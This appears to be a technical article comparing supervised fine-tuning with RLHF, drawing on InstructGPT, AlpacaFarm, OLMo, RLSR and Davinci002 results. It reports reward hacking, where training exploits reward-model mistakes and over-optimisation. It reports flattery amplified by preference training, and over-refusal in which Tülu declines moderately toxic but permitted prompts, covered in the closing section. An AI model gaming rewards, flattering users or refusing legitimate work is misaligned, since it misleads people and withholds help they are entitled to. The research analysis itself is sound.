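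$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained, the only way to raise the objective is to lower the reverse divergence.

A target distribution with two peaks, or modes, shows why the direction matters. Suppose a traveller asks the way to a town that has two good roads to it, one along the coast and one through the mountains. Each answer names a road and then describes a route. In nearly all of the target's answers, the route matches the named road. The model is too simple to connect the two parts, so it picks them independently.

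| Answer | Target | Best fit by forward KL | Best fit by reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road, coast directions | 49% | 25% | 95% |
| Mountain road, mountain directions | 49% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Name and directions that do not match | 2% | 50% | 5% |

The forward fit covers both good answers, so half of its answers send the traveller the wrong way. The reverse fit settles on one road, though the mountain road would have been just as good, and is wrong 5% of the time. Each fit does much better on its own measure. The forward divergence is 0.60 for the forward fit and 2.96 for the reverse fit, while the reverse divergence is 1.27 for the forward fit and 0.67 for the reverse fit.

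A real language model would not fail on this example, because it chooses each token based on the earlier ones. If a model can reproduce the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the direction makes no difference. The argument applies only when the model is too small for its data or has too little data, and how strongly it applies then varies.

SFT could also learn from bad answers if developers added some. One way is to treat the demonstrations as good and the model's own outputs as bad, but Swamy and colleagues prove that the simplest version of this method gives exactly the same average update as SFT. Pushing down all of a model's outputs in proportion to how often it writes them has no effect on average, so the gain has to come from somebody judging which outputs are bad.

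Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *RIFT* why training collapses if a developer uses such judgements simply to reverse the sign of the SFT loss for wrong answers. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the model can keep lowering its loss by pushing a wrong answer's probability towards zero, and the gradient with respect to that probability grows without bound as the probability shrinks. Their method penalises the probability of a wrong answer instead of its logarithm, which keeps the penalty finite. Jiang and colleagues also describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This is good evidence that wrong answers contain useful information, at least where a program can identify them.

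### Demonstrations that teach a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and first author on the PPO paper, made the best-known argument against SFT in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, he said models hallucinate either because they follow a pattern, such as by accepting a false premise or continuing an earlier mistake, or because they guess wrong. He described pretraining as giving a model something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns those facts into answers.

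The person who writes a demonstration cannot see which facts the model has already learned. Suppose a demonstration names the engineer who designed a certain bridge. If the model has already learned that fact, SFT trains it to state what it has learned. If it hasn't, SFT trains it to answer such questions with a confident but baseless name. A cautious writer can cause the opposite problem, because answering "I don't know" when the model has learned the fact trains it to hold back.

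Gao, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, makes the same point about any imitator whose demonstrator knows more than it does. Goldberg (2023), a computational linguist, had been puzzled about why demonstrations would not be enough. He came to think that models such as ChatGPT need reinforcement learning because SFT encourages guessing when a question draws on the model's stored knowledge. Schulman concluded, according to the summary on Upcarta, that RLHF can help a model to be truthful and to express uncertainty.

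Reinforcement learning can do this because it scores the answers the model actually gives. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering, so it does best to answer only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c = 3$ it is 75%. Training on these rewards leads the model to use its own confidence, so nobody has to know in advance which facts it has learned.

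But this works only if the scorer knows which answers are correct. Ordinary preference data come from people who may well prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know", and a reward model fitted to their choices would encourage more guessing. Developers can also use SFT to reduce guessing by testing what the model knows, writing "I don't know" as the answer to questions it keeps getting wrong, and fine-tuning on the result.

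In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions wrongly, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this increase in errors. The result supports the claim that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess, but the experiment involved no RLHF, so it could not show that RLHF does better. The result is also compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that SFT can teach a model new facts that it can use, since both effects can occur in the same training run.

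In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire compared SFT with reinforcement learning on hallucination, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to spot claims that were probably false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, correct or retract it, and other probes scored the attempt to produce the reward. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, so the reinforcement learning used no human feedback.

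| Reduction in false claims, compared with the original model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's unaided answers | none | 10% |
| Counting the corrections and retractions it offered separately | 9.6% | 31% |

The original model made about 17.5 false claims in an answer with about 63 checkable claims, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 15.8. In another version of the test, the corrections went into the answer as the model wrote it. With SFT, false claims then fell by 39.4%, a reduction 8 points larger than the original model's under the same monitoring but more than 15 points smaller than that of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the reduction came from the rest of the answer, because the model made fewer and safer claims after correcting itself. Language models can evidently recover from mistakes to some extent, even though they cannot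 delete what they have already written.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their SFT comparison is limited. They evaluated the SFT model with one random seed and the reinforcement learning model with three. They dropped an earlier SFT attempt, which used only corrections, without fully evaluating it. In the later attempt they tried two learning rates, and the higher one often produced gibberish. Reinforcement learning also involved far more training. It scored about 11.8 million attempts, while the number of SFT steps implies about 176,000 examples, each seen twice.

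Gemini had accepted 176,537 of the original model's own corrections and retractions, and SFT apparently used just those. If so, the model wrote the demonstrations itself, and the weak result for SFT can hardly be due to an expert who knew more than the model. The experiment is better evidence for fresh practice and for learning from failures than for Schulman's argument. It also depended on a good source of reward. In an earlier version, the team used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the model hallucinated more than before.

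### What RLHF costs

Defenders of SFT reply that reward models introduce problems that demonstrations do not. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Contractors' quick comparisons approximate what users value, and the reward model approximates the contractors' judgments.

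Training against a reward model leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Suppose one response in a hundred has a quirk that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. With best-of-4 sampling, the user sees such a response 4% of the time. With best-of-100 the figure is 63%, and with the 1,024 samples that Dubois and colleagues used, the user almost always sees one. Searching harder for a high score therefore makes the result depend more on the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judges. As they trained against a smaller reward model, the large model's scores rose and then fell.

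The KL penalty limits this but does not prevent it, because the penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes less likely under the reference model. If the reference model would write a certain response once in a million times, a model that always writes it incurs a penalty of only $13.8\beta$, or 1.4 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model can easily overrate a response by more than that. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues more generally that a model trained to predict people must assign some probability to odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that reinforcement learning will find and exploit it. Training on demonstrations does not reward a model for finding responses that none of its demonstrators would have written.

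Flattery arises from the judges' own mistakes, which RLHF can amplify. Suppose that people choose an answer that agrees with them over a more accurate one 60% of the time, and that the SFT model gives the two equally often. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers would produce flattery 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the same preference gives a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is about 58 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the model flatters 98% of the time.

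The same arithmetic reduces diversity. If people prefer one of two equally good poems 52% of the time, a margin that may be due to chance, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives that poem 69% of the time. There is also a second cause, shown in the road example: a limited model trained on the reverse divergence drops one of two good answers. This may do no harm for a factual question, but someone who wants ten ideas for a story will notice the lack of variety.

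### Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers

Much of the case for RLHF is that the model trains on its own responses, which suit its existing knowledge, and that judges can choose among answers they could not have written. SFT can gain both advantages through expert iteration, in which developers fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring responses.

In the example about the moon, suppose the SFT model writes three replies at a time and the reward model picks the best. The chosen replies would be evasive 12.5% of the time, correct but technical 38.7%, and correct and simple 48.8%. A model that gave replies in those proportions would score 1.00 on the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$. The highest possible score is 1.03, and the unchanged SFT model scores 0.70.

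A short derivation explains why filtering gets so close. For any positive number $z$, $z \ge 1 + \log z$. If rewards are never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r\,] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[r\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

On the right-hand side, training can change only the average of $r\log\pi_\theta(y)$. If the reward is 1 for responses the developer keeps and 0 for the rest, raising this average is the same as SFT on the kept responses. Jiang and colleagues credit this view to Qin and Springenberg. SFT on filtered outputs therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound is exact for the model that generated the samples and loosens as training changes the model, which is a reason to collect fresh samples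 periodically.

*RIFT*, by Liu and colleagues, measures how much of the benefit remains in mathematics. Their models wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 problems, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. The figures are average scores over seven tests.

| Base model | Untuned | SFT on the dataset's solutions | SFT on its own correct solutions | Own correct and wrong solutions |
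|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0 | 28.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 44.3 |

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the dataset's solutions was slightly worse than not tuning it. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions produced 85% of the gain from training on both its correct and wrong solutions. That share was 87% for Qwen3-1.7B but only 21% for the smallest model. The 21% may be an exception, because the share ranged from 71% to 88% across all three models when the team repeated the experiment with 4,000 problems from another dataset. The team used a learning rate five times higher for SFT than for the method that included wrong solutions, which could account for part of the difference.

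A program can check the answers to these problems, but human preferences are less reliable. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, SFT, apparently on the model's own accepted corrections, achieved only about a third of the reduction that reinforcement learning did. Filtering also reproduces faults in the judgements. For example, a reward model that favours flattery will select flattering answers. This method doesn't require PPO, but it still requires judgements of the answers.

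## The same base model with and without preference training

We can't tell from ChatGPT's lead over Alpaca and Vicuna how much RLHF contributed, because the base models and training data differed too. In 2022, OpenAI had people compare versions of GPT-3 tuned with and without preference data, and a Stanford team did the same with LLaMA in 2023. People preferred the versions with preference training both times, but SFT accounted for much more of the total improvement in the Stanford experiment.

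Even when two models share a base model, the preference-trained one has usually also had more human input and more training, and either could explain part of its lead.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size, they made one version by SFT on contractors' demonstrations and others by PPO. For the version they call InstructGPT, they also mixed pretraining text into the PPO stage. Contractors then compared the models' responses to prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data.

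At 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, give or take two points. The order was the same for the smaller models, though the paper only plots those results. Untuned GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, then SFT, then PPO. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

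The contractors also preferred InstructGPT to untuned GPT-3 85% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points, and InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model corresponds to a lead of 1.01. SFT therefore accounted for about 0.72 of the 1.73 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, or 41%, and RLHF accounted for the rest. This estimate is rough because it combines separate comparisons.

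The choice of SFT data mattered about as much as RLHF did. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from either FLAN or T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. These versions had win rates of 29.8% and 26.8%, respectively, against the SFT model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The loss from using T0 instead of the demonstrations was about as large as OpenAI's gain from RLHF.

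OpenAI's two versions differed in more than preference training. OpenAI trained the SFT model for 16 passes through the demonstrations, but started PPO from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. It also used the reward model to choose which SFT model to test, so the "SFT alone" model also benefited somewhat from preference data.

But RLHF had larger advantages. Contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts for it, and its training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for SFT. OpenAI did not test how SFT would have performed if the contractors had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations. The 73.4% therefore measures what RLHF adds to an SFT model, not which method makes better use of a fixed budget.

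Tests with known answers gave a more mixed result. The table shows scores for the largest models, with worked examples in every prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
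| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The large gain on this benchmark supports Schulman's claim that RLHF can make a model more truthful. PPO also roughly doubled the SFT score at the smaller sizes, from 26.7% to 52.4% at 1.3 billion parameters and from 25.3% to 57.4% at 6 billion.

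SFT raised GPT-3's share of truthful answers from 28.4% to 51.5%, although the argument about guessing might imply a decrease. Almost half of those truthful answers were uninformative, whereas nearly all the truthful answers with PPO were informative.

On reading comprehension and translation, PPO alone did much worse than SFT. OpenAI called such losses an "alignment tax" and recovered most of them by mixing pretraining text into PPO training. The SFT model in the table was trained without this mix, so InstructGPT's higher scores on some of these tests may be due as much to the pretraining text as to human feedback. When prompts asked for biased and offensive language, the SFT model was less toxic, with an average toxicity score of 0.26 compared with InstructGPT's 0.40.

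### AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaMA 7B. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions, and crowdworkers chose the better answer, at a total cost of $3,000. The team trained a reward model on those choices and ran PPO on 20,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers with Davinci003's on 805 instructions.

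| Model | Learned from comparisons | Win rate against Davinci003 | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | no | 6.5% | 951 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | no | 44.3% | 278 |
| SFT, 52,000 examples (Alpaca) | no | 40.7% | 383 |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | yes | 37.9% | 371 |
| Expert iteration | yes | 45.7% | 458 |
| Best-of-$n$ sampling | yes | 50.7% | 565 |
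| PPO | yes | 55.1% | 624–683 |

The lengths for expert iteration and best-of-$n$ were measured with 16 samples per prompt. The paper's main results label the 50.7% as best-of-1,024, but another table gives 51% for best-of-16.

SFT raised the win rate by 37.8 points and PPO raised it by another 10.8, so SFT supplied 78% of the gain. On the Bradley–Terry scale, SFT's share was 85%, about twice its share in InstructGPT. PPO's contribution was more than four times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

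The source of the demonstrations probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Contractors wrote OpenAI's demonstrations, whereas Davinci003 generated Alpaca's and was also the comparison model in the test. A model that copied Davinci003 perfectly would have a win rate of 50%, so better copying could have raised the SFT model's 44.3% by only about 6 points. PPO took LLaMA to 55.1%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 58%, so it beat the model it was first trained to copy.

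More of the same SFT data had no clear benefit. The model trained on 52,000 examples had a slightly lower win rate than the one trained on 10,000, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone who favors SFT alone would therefore have to argue that better demonstrations would help.

The other rows show that results depend heavily on how a developer uses the comparisons. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring answers, was barely better than plain SFT. In mathematics, by contrast, SFT on a model's own correct solutions often achieved most of the available gain. Dubois and colleagues ran only one round of expert iteration, and their reward model was a less reliable filter than a program that checks answers.

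Fine-tuning on the answers that crowdworkers preferred made the model worse. The better of two answers from a 7-billion-parameter model may still be poor, and the model had previously learned from Davinci003's answers. Dubois and colleagues also sampled the pairs with more randomness than they used in the final test. PPO gained ten points from the same comparisons, so they contained useful information that the model did not learn by copying the preferred answers.

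The quality of the feedback also mattered. Dubois and colleagues repeated PPO with language models instead of crowdworkers as judges. They made one set of simulated judges as inconsistent as people, partly by reversing a quarter of their choices. When people evaluated the resulting model, its win rate was 43%, no better than SFT. Training with a single, consistent GPT-4 judge raised the win rate to 50%. DPO and PPO tied at 46.8% when simulated judges both supplied the training feedback and evaluated the results, but the team did not test DPO with human judges.

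### Longer answers

PPO more than doubled the length of LLaMA's answers. They averaged 278 characters after SFT, 683 after 40 steps of PPO on the human comparisons, and 624 after 80 steps. The paper's main text gives 637, which is the figure for a model trained on simulated preferences. It also misprints the unit as tokens, but the models could write no more than 300 tokens.

The crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time and preferred an answer with a list 69% of the time. On a test question about the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named them in a single sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each one. The PPO model's answer is more useful to most readers, so some of the preference for length is reasonable.

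In other cases the extra length added mistakes. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model answered that the German people did. The PPO model gave a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues write that it is unclear whether preference training improved their models' knowledge or faithfulness to the facts.

By a rough calculation, length alone could account for PPO's 10.8-point gain if PPO had turned the shorter answer into the longer one in 45% of the pairs. If the longer answer wins 62% of the time, each such switch raises an answer's chance of winning by 24 points, from 38% to 62%. This assumes that longer answers won more often only because of their length, which is too strong, since they may also have been better.

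Length cannot explain all the win rates in the table. Untuned LLaMA wrote the longest answers and had the lowest win rate, and the model trained on preferred answers wrote more than the first SFT model but did worse. But among the three methods that used a reward model, the win rate rose with length. A length-controlled win rate, which estimates what judges would prefer if the answers were equally long, would be a better test of PPO's gain.

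Answer length also undermines the paper's surprising finding that crowdworkers gave the PPO model a higher win rate against Davinci003 than they gave ChatGPT, which scored 52.9%. The researchers had told ChatGPT to write fewer than 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333. On *AlpacaEval*, where ChatGPT had no such limit and a slightly different automatic judge picked the winners, Dubois and colleagues report win rates of 89% for ChatGPT and 44% for the PPO model.

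### Open models with a copy from every stage

The SFT sets in both experiments were tiny by current standards. Newer evidence comes from developers who release a copy of their model after each stage of tuning, so anyone can test the same model before and after preference training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how tuning changes language models, used three base models with such copies: OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus 1.5 8B, from a Swiss project.

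Most of the reinforcement learning in the OLMo models is not RLHF. The models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains them on problems that a program can check. Comparing the copies before and after DPO therefore isolates the effect of preference training, while the final model's lead over the SFT copy also includes any gains from the last stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 2, credits that stage with notable and consistent improvements in test scores.

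The amounts of data are now very different from those in InstructGPT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the training of two versions of OLMo 3 7B. "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers, and "Instruct" is for ordinary conversation.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | starts from the Think SFT copy, then about 2.2 million more examples, some from OpenAI's models |
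| DPO | about 200,000 pairs | about 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts, with verifiable rewards | the same stage |

Think's SFT set was nearly 180 times as large as InstructGPT's. The preference data have also changed. Many of the pairs come from Delta Learning, which *Olmo 3* (2025) names as its method of preference tuning. This method pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as preferred, so nobody has to compare the two. For Instruct, the developers added pairs that GPT models had judged. A gain from DPO in OLMo 3 is therefore evidence for preference training, but it provides little evidence about the value of human feedback.

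*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports scores for a model trained in a different sequence: SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, and a final stage that trains the model to follow a written charter. Every stage raised the overall average. Over the whole sequence, the average rose 7.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model (from 47.3% to 55.0%) and 9.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter model (from 52.2% to 61.2%). DPO accounted for only part of these gains, but it still improved the average after both SFT and reinforcement learning.

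The gains were less than half as large on a held-out set of tests, at 3.5 and 3.2 points. Developers base many choices on test scores, so gains on held-out tests better predict how the model will do on new tasks.

Preference training lengthened answers again. In the larger Apertus model, reinforcement learning shortened the average reply on three chat tests from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. The developers wanted longer replies and cite the short ones as a reason for adding DPO. A gain in win rate after such a change has the same weakness as the gain in AlpacaFarm.

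The SFT checkpoint of one of these models probably also understates what SFT alone can do, because its developers built it as a starting point for later stages. A team that planned to stop after SFT might choose different examples, train for longer, and put more effort into safety or style.

### The same demonstrations as a reward

In the experiments so far, the preference-trained model learned from judgements that the SFT model never had. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) removed this difference by using the same demonstrations for both SFT and reinforcement learning. The method is not RLHF, because nobody compared answers, but it tests whether a model gains from training on its own outputs when it receives no extra information.

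In their method, which they call reinforcement learning with supervised reward, the base model writes eight responses to each prompt. An embedding model then turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the demonstration. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

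Here $y$ is the model's response, $y^*$ is the demonstration and $E$ is the embedding model. The reward is 1 when the embeddings of $y$ and $y^*$ point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A response can therefore get a high reward even if its wording is quite different from the demonstration's, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce the demonstration token by token.

The team used three base models and 100,000 examples from each of two public datasets, Tülu and Infinity. The table gives results for the smaller of two embedding models, with length-controlled win rates from *AlpacaEval*. IFEval tests whether models follow rules such as "use only lowercase".

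| Base model and dataset | Win rate: SFT | Win rate: RL | Win rate: SFT, then RL | IFEval: SFT | IFEval: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 10.8% | 58.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tülu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 15.7% | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Tülu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 24.7% | 46.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% | 50.4 | 55.5 |
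| Qwen2.5-32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% | 64.3 | 67.2 |

Reinforcement learning had a higher win rate than SFT in four of the six cases, and in five with the larger embedding model. SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat SFT alone in all six. Both stages used the same demonstrations, so the model evidently had not learned all it could from them through SFT alone.

These gains did not come from longer answers. On the Tülu data, Llama's answers averaged 2,205 characters after SFT and 1,177 after reinforcement learning. Apertus's answers also got shorter after its reinforcement learning stage, which suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, determines whether answers grow.

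On IFEval, reinforcement learning could not replace SFT for Llama. The untuned model scored 18.0, and reinforcement learning on the Tülu data raised this only to 20.6. SFT raised it to 58.4, and reinforcement learning after SFT raised it further, to 62.7. A base model that almost never obeys a rule produces few good attempts for reinforcement learning to reward. The reward may also not depend on whether the model follows such rules, because a sentence means much the same in capitals as in lowercase. The Qwen models did far better without SFT, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen2.5 base models answer questions reliably before tuning.

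Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, bias and factual accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B and the Tülu data, the reinforcement learning version beat the SFT version on 14 of them, but so did the untuned base model. In school mathematics, for example, the base model scored 81.5%, the SFT version 73.5% and the reinforcement learning version 83.2%. Much of the reinforcement learning version's advantage therefore came from avoiding the damage SFT did.

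SFT might have done less damage at a lower learning rate. The team's SFT learning rate was ten times the rate for reinforcement learning on Qwen and 30 times the rate on Llama. They tuned the reinforcement learning rates for stability but used a single SFT rate for all three models. They also ran the two methods in different software packages because the SFT code in the first was unstable. SFT did score better on HumanEval, a test of short programs, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 56.7% to 65.2% while reinforcement learning left the score unchanged.

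### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

To settle whether SFT alone can match RLHF, researchers would need a base model whose pretraining text contained no chat data, so that the comparison did not start with SFT already half done. They would also need demonstrations from people, or from a teacher that had not itself gone through RLHF. They could then make four versions of the model:

- SFT on a basic set of demonstrations;
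- SFT on a larger or better set, with extra money spent on demonstrations;
- SFT on the model's own best answers, with the same extra money spent on human comparisons;
- PPO or DPO with those same comparisons.

Comparing the second and fourth versions would show whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy demonstrations or comparisons. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether preference training makes better use of the comparisons than SFT can. Each version would need the same amount of computation, including that used to generate practice answers, and an equally careful search for good settings. Training each version several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

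The judges should be people who did not supply the training comparisons, and the win rates should account for response length. Researchers would also need tests with known answers, conversations with follow-up questions, and harmful or misleading prompts, because InstructGPT's results varied so much between kinds of test.

AlpacaFarm comes closest to this design, since it compared a larger SFT set, expert iteration and PPO from the same starting point, but its budgets were far from equal. At Alpaca's prices, the $3,000 that Dubois and colleagues spent on comparisons would have bought more than 300,000 further demonstrations. Results were flat between 10,000 and 52,000 demonstrations, which suggests that more from Davinci003 would have helped little, but the same money might have bought fewer, better ones. The judges also came from the same pool of crowdworkers that supplied the comparisons,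 and the answers they preferred were more than twice as long.

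## Whether models trained on ChatGPT's answers depend on ChatGPT's RLHF

Alpaca was fine-tuned on answers from Davinci003, and Vicuna mostly on conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained both Davinci003 and ChatGPT with RLHF. Defenders of RLHF therefore object that neither Alpaca nor Vicuna tests SFT alone, although their developers ran no reinforcement learning. Even the version of LLaMA that AlpacaFarm counted as SFT alone was fine-tuned on Davinci003's answers.

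The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what someone wants to show. Alpaca and Vicuna are evidence that SFT can pass on behaviour that RLHF produced, which is all that a small team with access to ChatGPT needs. They are not evidence that SFT can produce the same behaviour when RLHF played no part in producing its training text. A company that wants to build a better assistant than any that exists would need that to be true to do without RLHF, because it has no better model to copy.

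### How OpenAI trained the teachers

OpenAI released Davinci002 (text-davinci-002) in mid-2022, a few months after the InstructGPT paper, and many people assumed that it was an RLHF model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on the model, after its writer had spent months discussing the model's odd habits as effects of RLHF. A side note on OpenAI's website had mentioned that the InstructGPT models on sale used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method.

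OpenAI later named this method FeedME and described it as SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human graders had rated 7 out of 7. Davinci003, released on 28 November 2022, was the first of these models that OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model.

Davinci002 had been useful enough that people mistook it for a product of RLHF, so the news made PPO look less necessary. A comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* called the difference between the two models "modest" and predicted that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to ChatGPT's RLHF. The prediction leaves open whether ChatGPT would write those dialogues, which is the inheritance claim, or people would, which is the independence claim.

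Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports small tests of Davinci002 and Davinci003. Scale, a data-labelling company, supplied OpenAI's human feedback, so it had an interest in a good result for Davinci003. It asked both models to sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, Davinci002 got 91.6% right and Davinci003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. With no examples, Davinci003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than Davinci002's, and about the same as Davinci002's with examples.

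Davinci003 was also much better at rhyme and metre, and its outputs were about 65% longer. When Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, Davinci003 used 42 words on average and Davinci002 used 23. The RLHF model was easier to use without examples, but it had no clear advantage at a simple task when the prompt included them.

Davinci002's quality is weak evidence for the independence claim because much of it probably came from a better base model. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an attempt to reconstruct the lineage of OpenAI's models, traces Davinci002, Davinci003 and ChatGPT to code-davinci-002, a model trained on both prose and code. Davinci001, which apparently started from the older GPT-3, was worse than Davinci002 in many ways. OpenAI tuned both with FeedME, so the tuning method can't explain the improvement.

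FeedME also relied on human judgement, since graders chose which outputs went into the training set. Davinci002 therefore suggests that a developer can make a good assistant without PPO, but not that it can do so without asking people to judge a model's outputs. When Dubois and colleagues tried a simpler version of FeedME, fine-tuning LLaMA on the answers that crowdworkers preferred, the model got worse.

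RLHF may have shaped Davinci002's training text. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said that the graded samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few or none from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had gone through RLHF, Davinci002 was also partly an imitation model, trained on the outputs of other OpenAI models.

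This uncertainty makes it harder to explain mode collapse, in which a model becomes very confident in a narrow range of outputs. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports more of it in Davinci002 than in RLHF models, although many people had blamed RLHF. Either SFT on top-rated samples narrows a model's outputs by itself, or Davinci002 was trained on samples from a model that RLHF had already narrowed. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because the company did not publish the data.

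### What students inherit from a teacher

Refusals are a good test of what a model has learned from ChatGPT, because a base model seldom refuses the way an assistant does. Gudibande and colleagues gave their models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text, and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. The models became less toxic as the amount of ChatGPT data grew, because they learned to decline much as ChatGPT does. They picked up this behaviour, along with ChatGPT's lists and summary paragraphs, without anyone writing safety examples for them.

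The experiment shows that the students learned caution from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's caution came from RLHF. It could have come from SFT, which OpenAI also used, because demonstrations can contain refusals. In the InstructGPT experiments, the SFT model was less toxic than the RLHF model when prompts asked for offensive language.

Students can also end up more cautious than their teachers. Wang and colleagues tested models on ToxiGen, which prompts them for hateful statements about various groups. They found that 27.7% of ChatGPT's outputs were toxic, compared with 10.6% of GPT-4's and 0.1% of those from Tülu 13B, a LLaMA model trained on a mixture of human-written data and GPT outputs. They suspect that models like Tülu overfit to refusals and decline anything moderately toxic, whereas the GPT models balance refusing with being helpful. If so, Tülu learned to refuse from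 its teachers but does so too readily.

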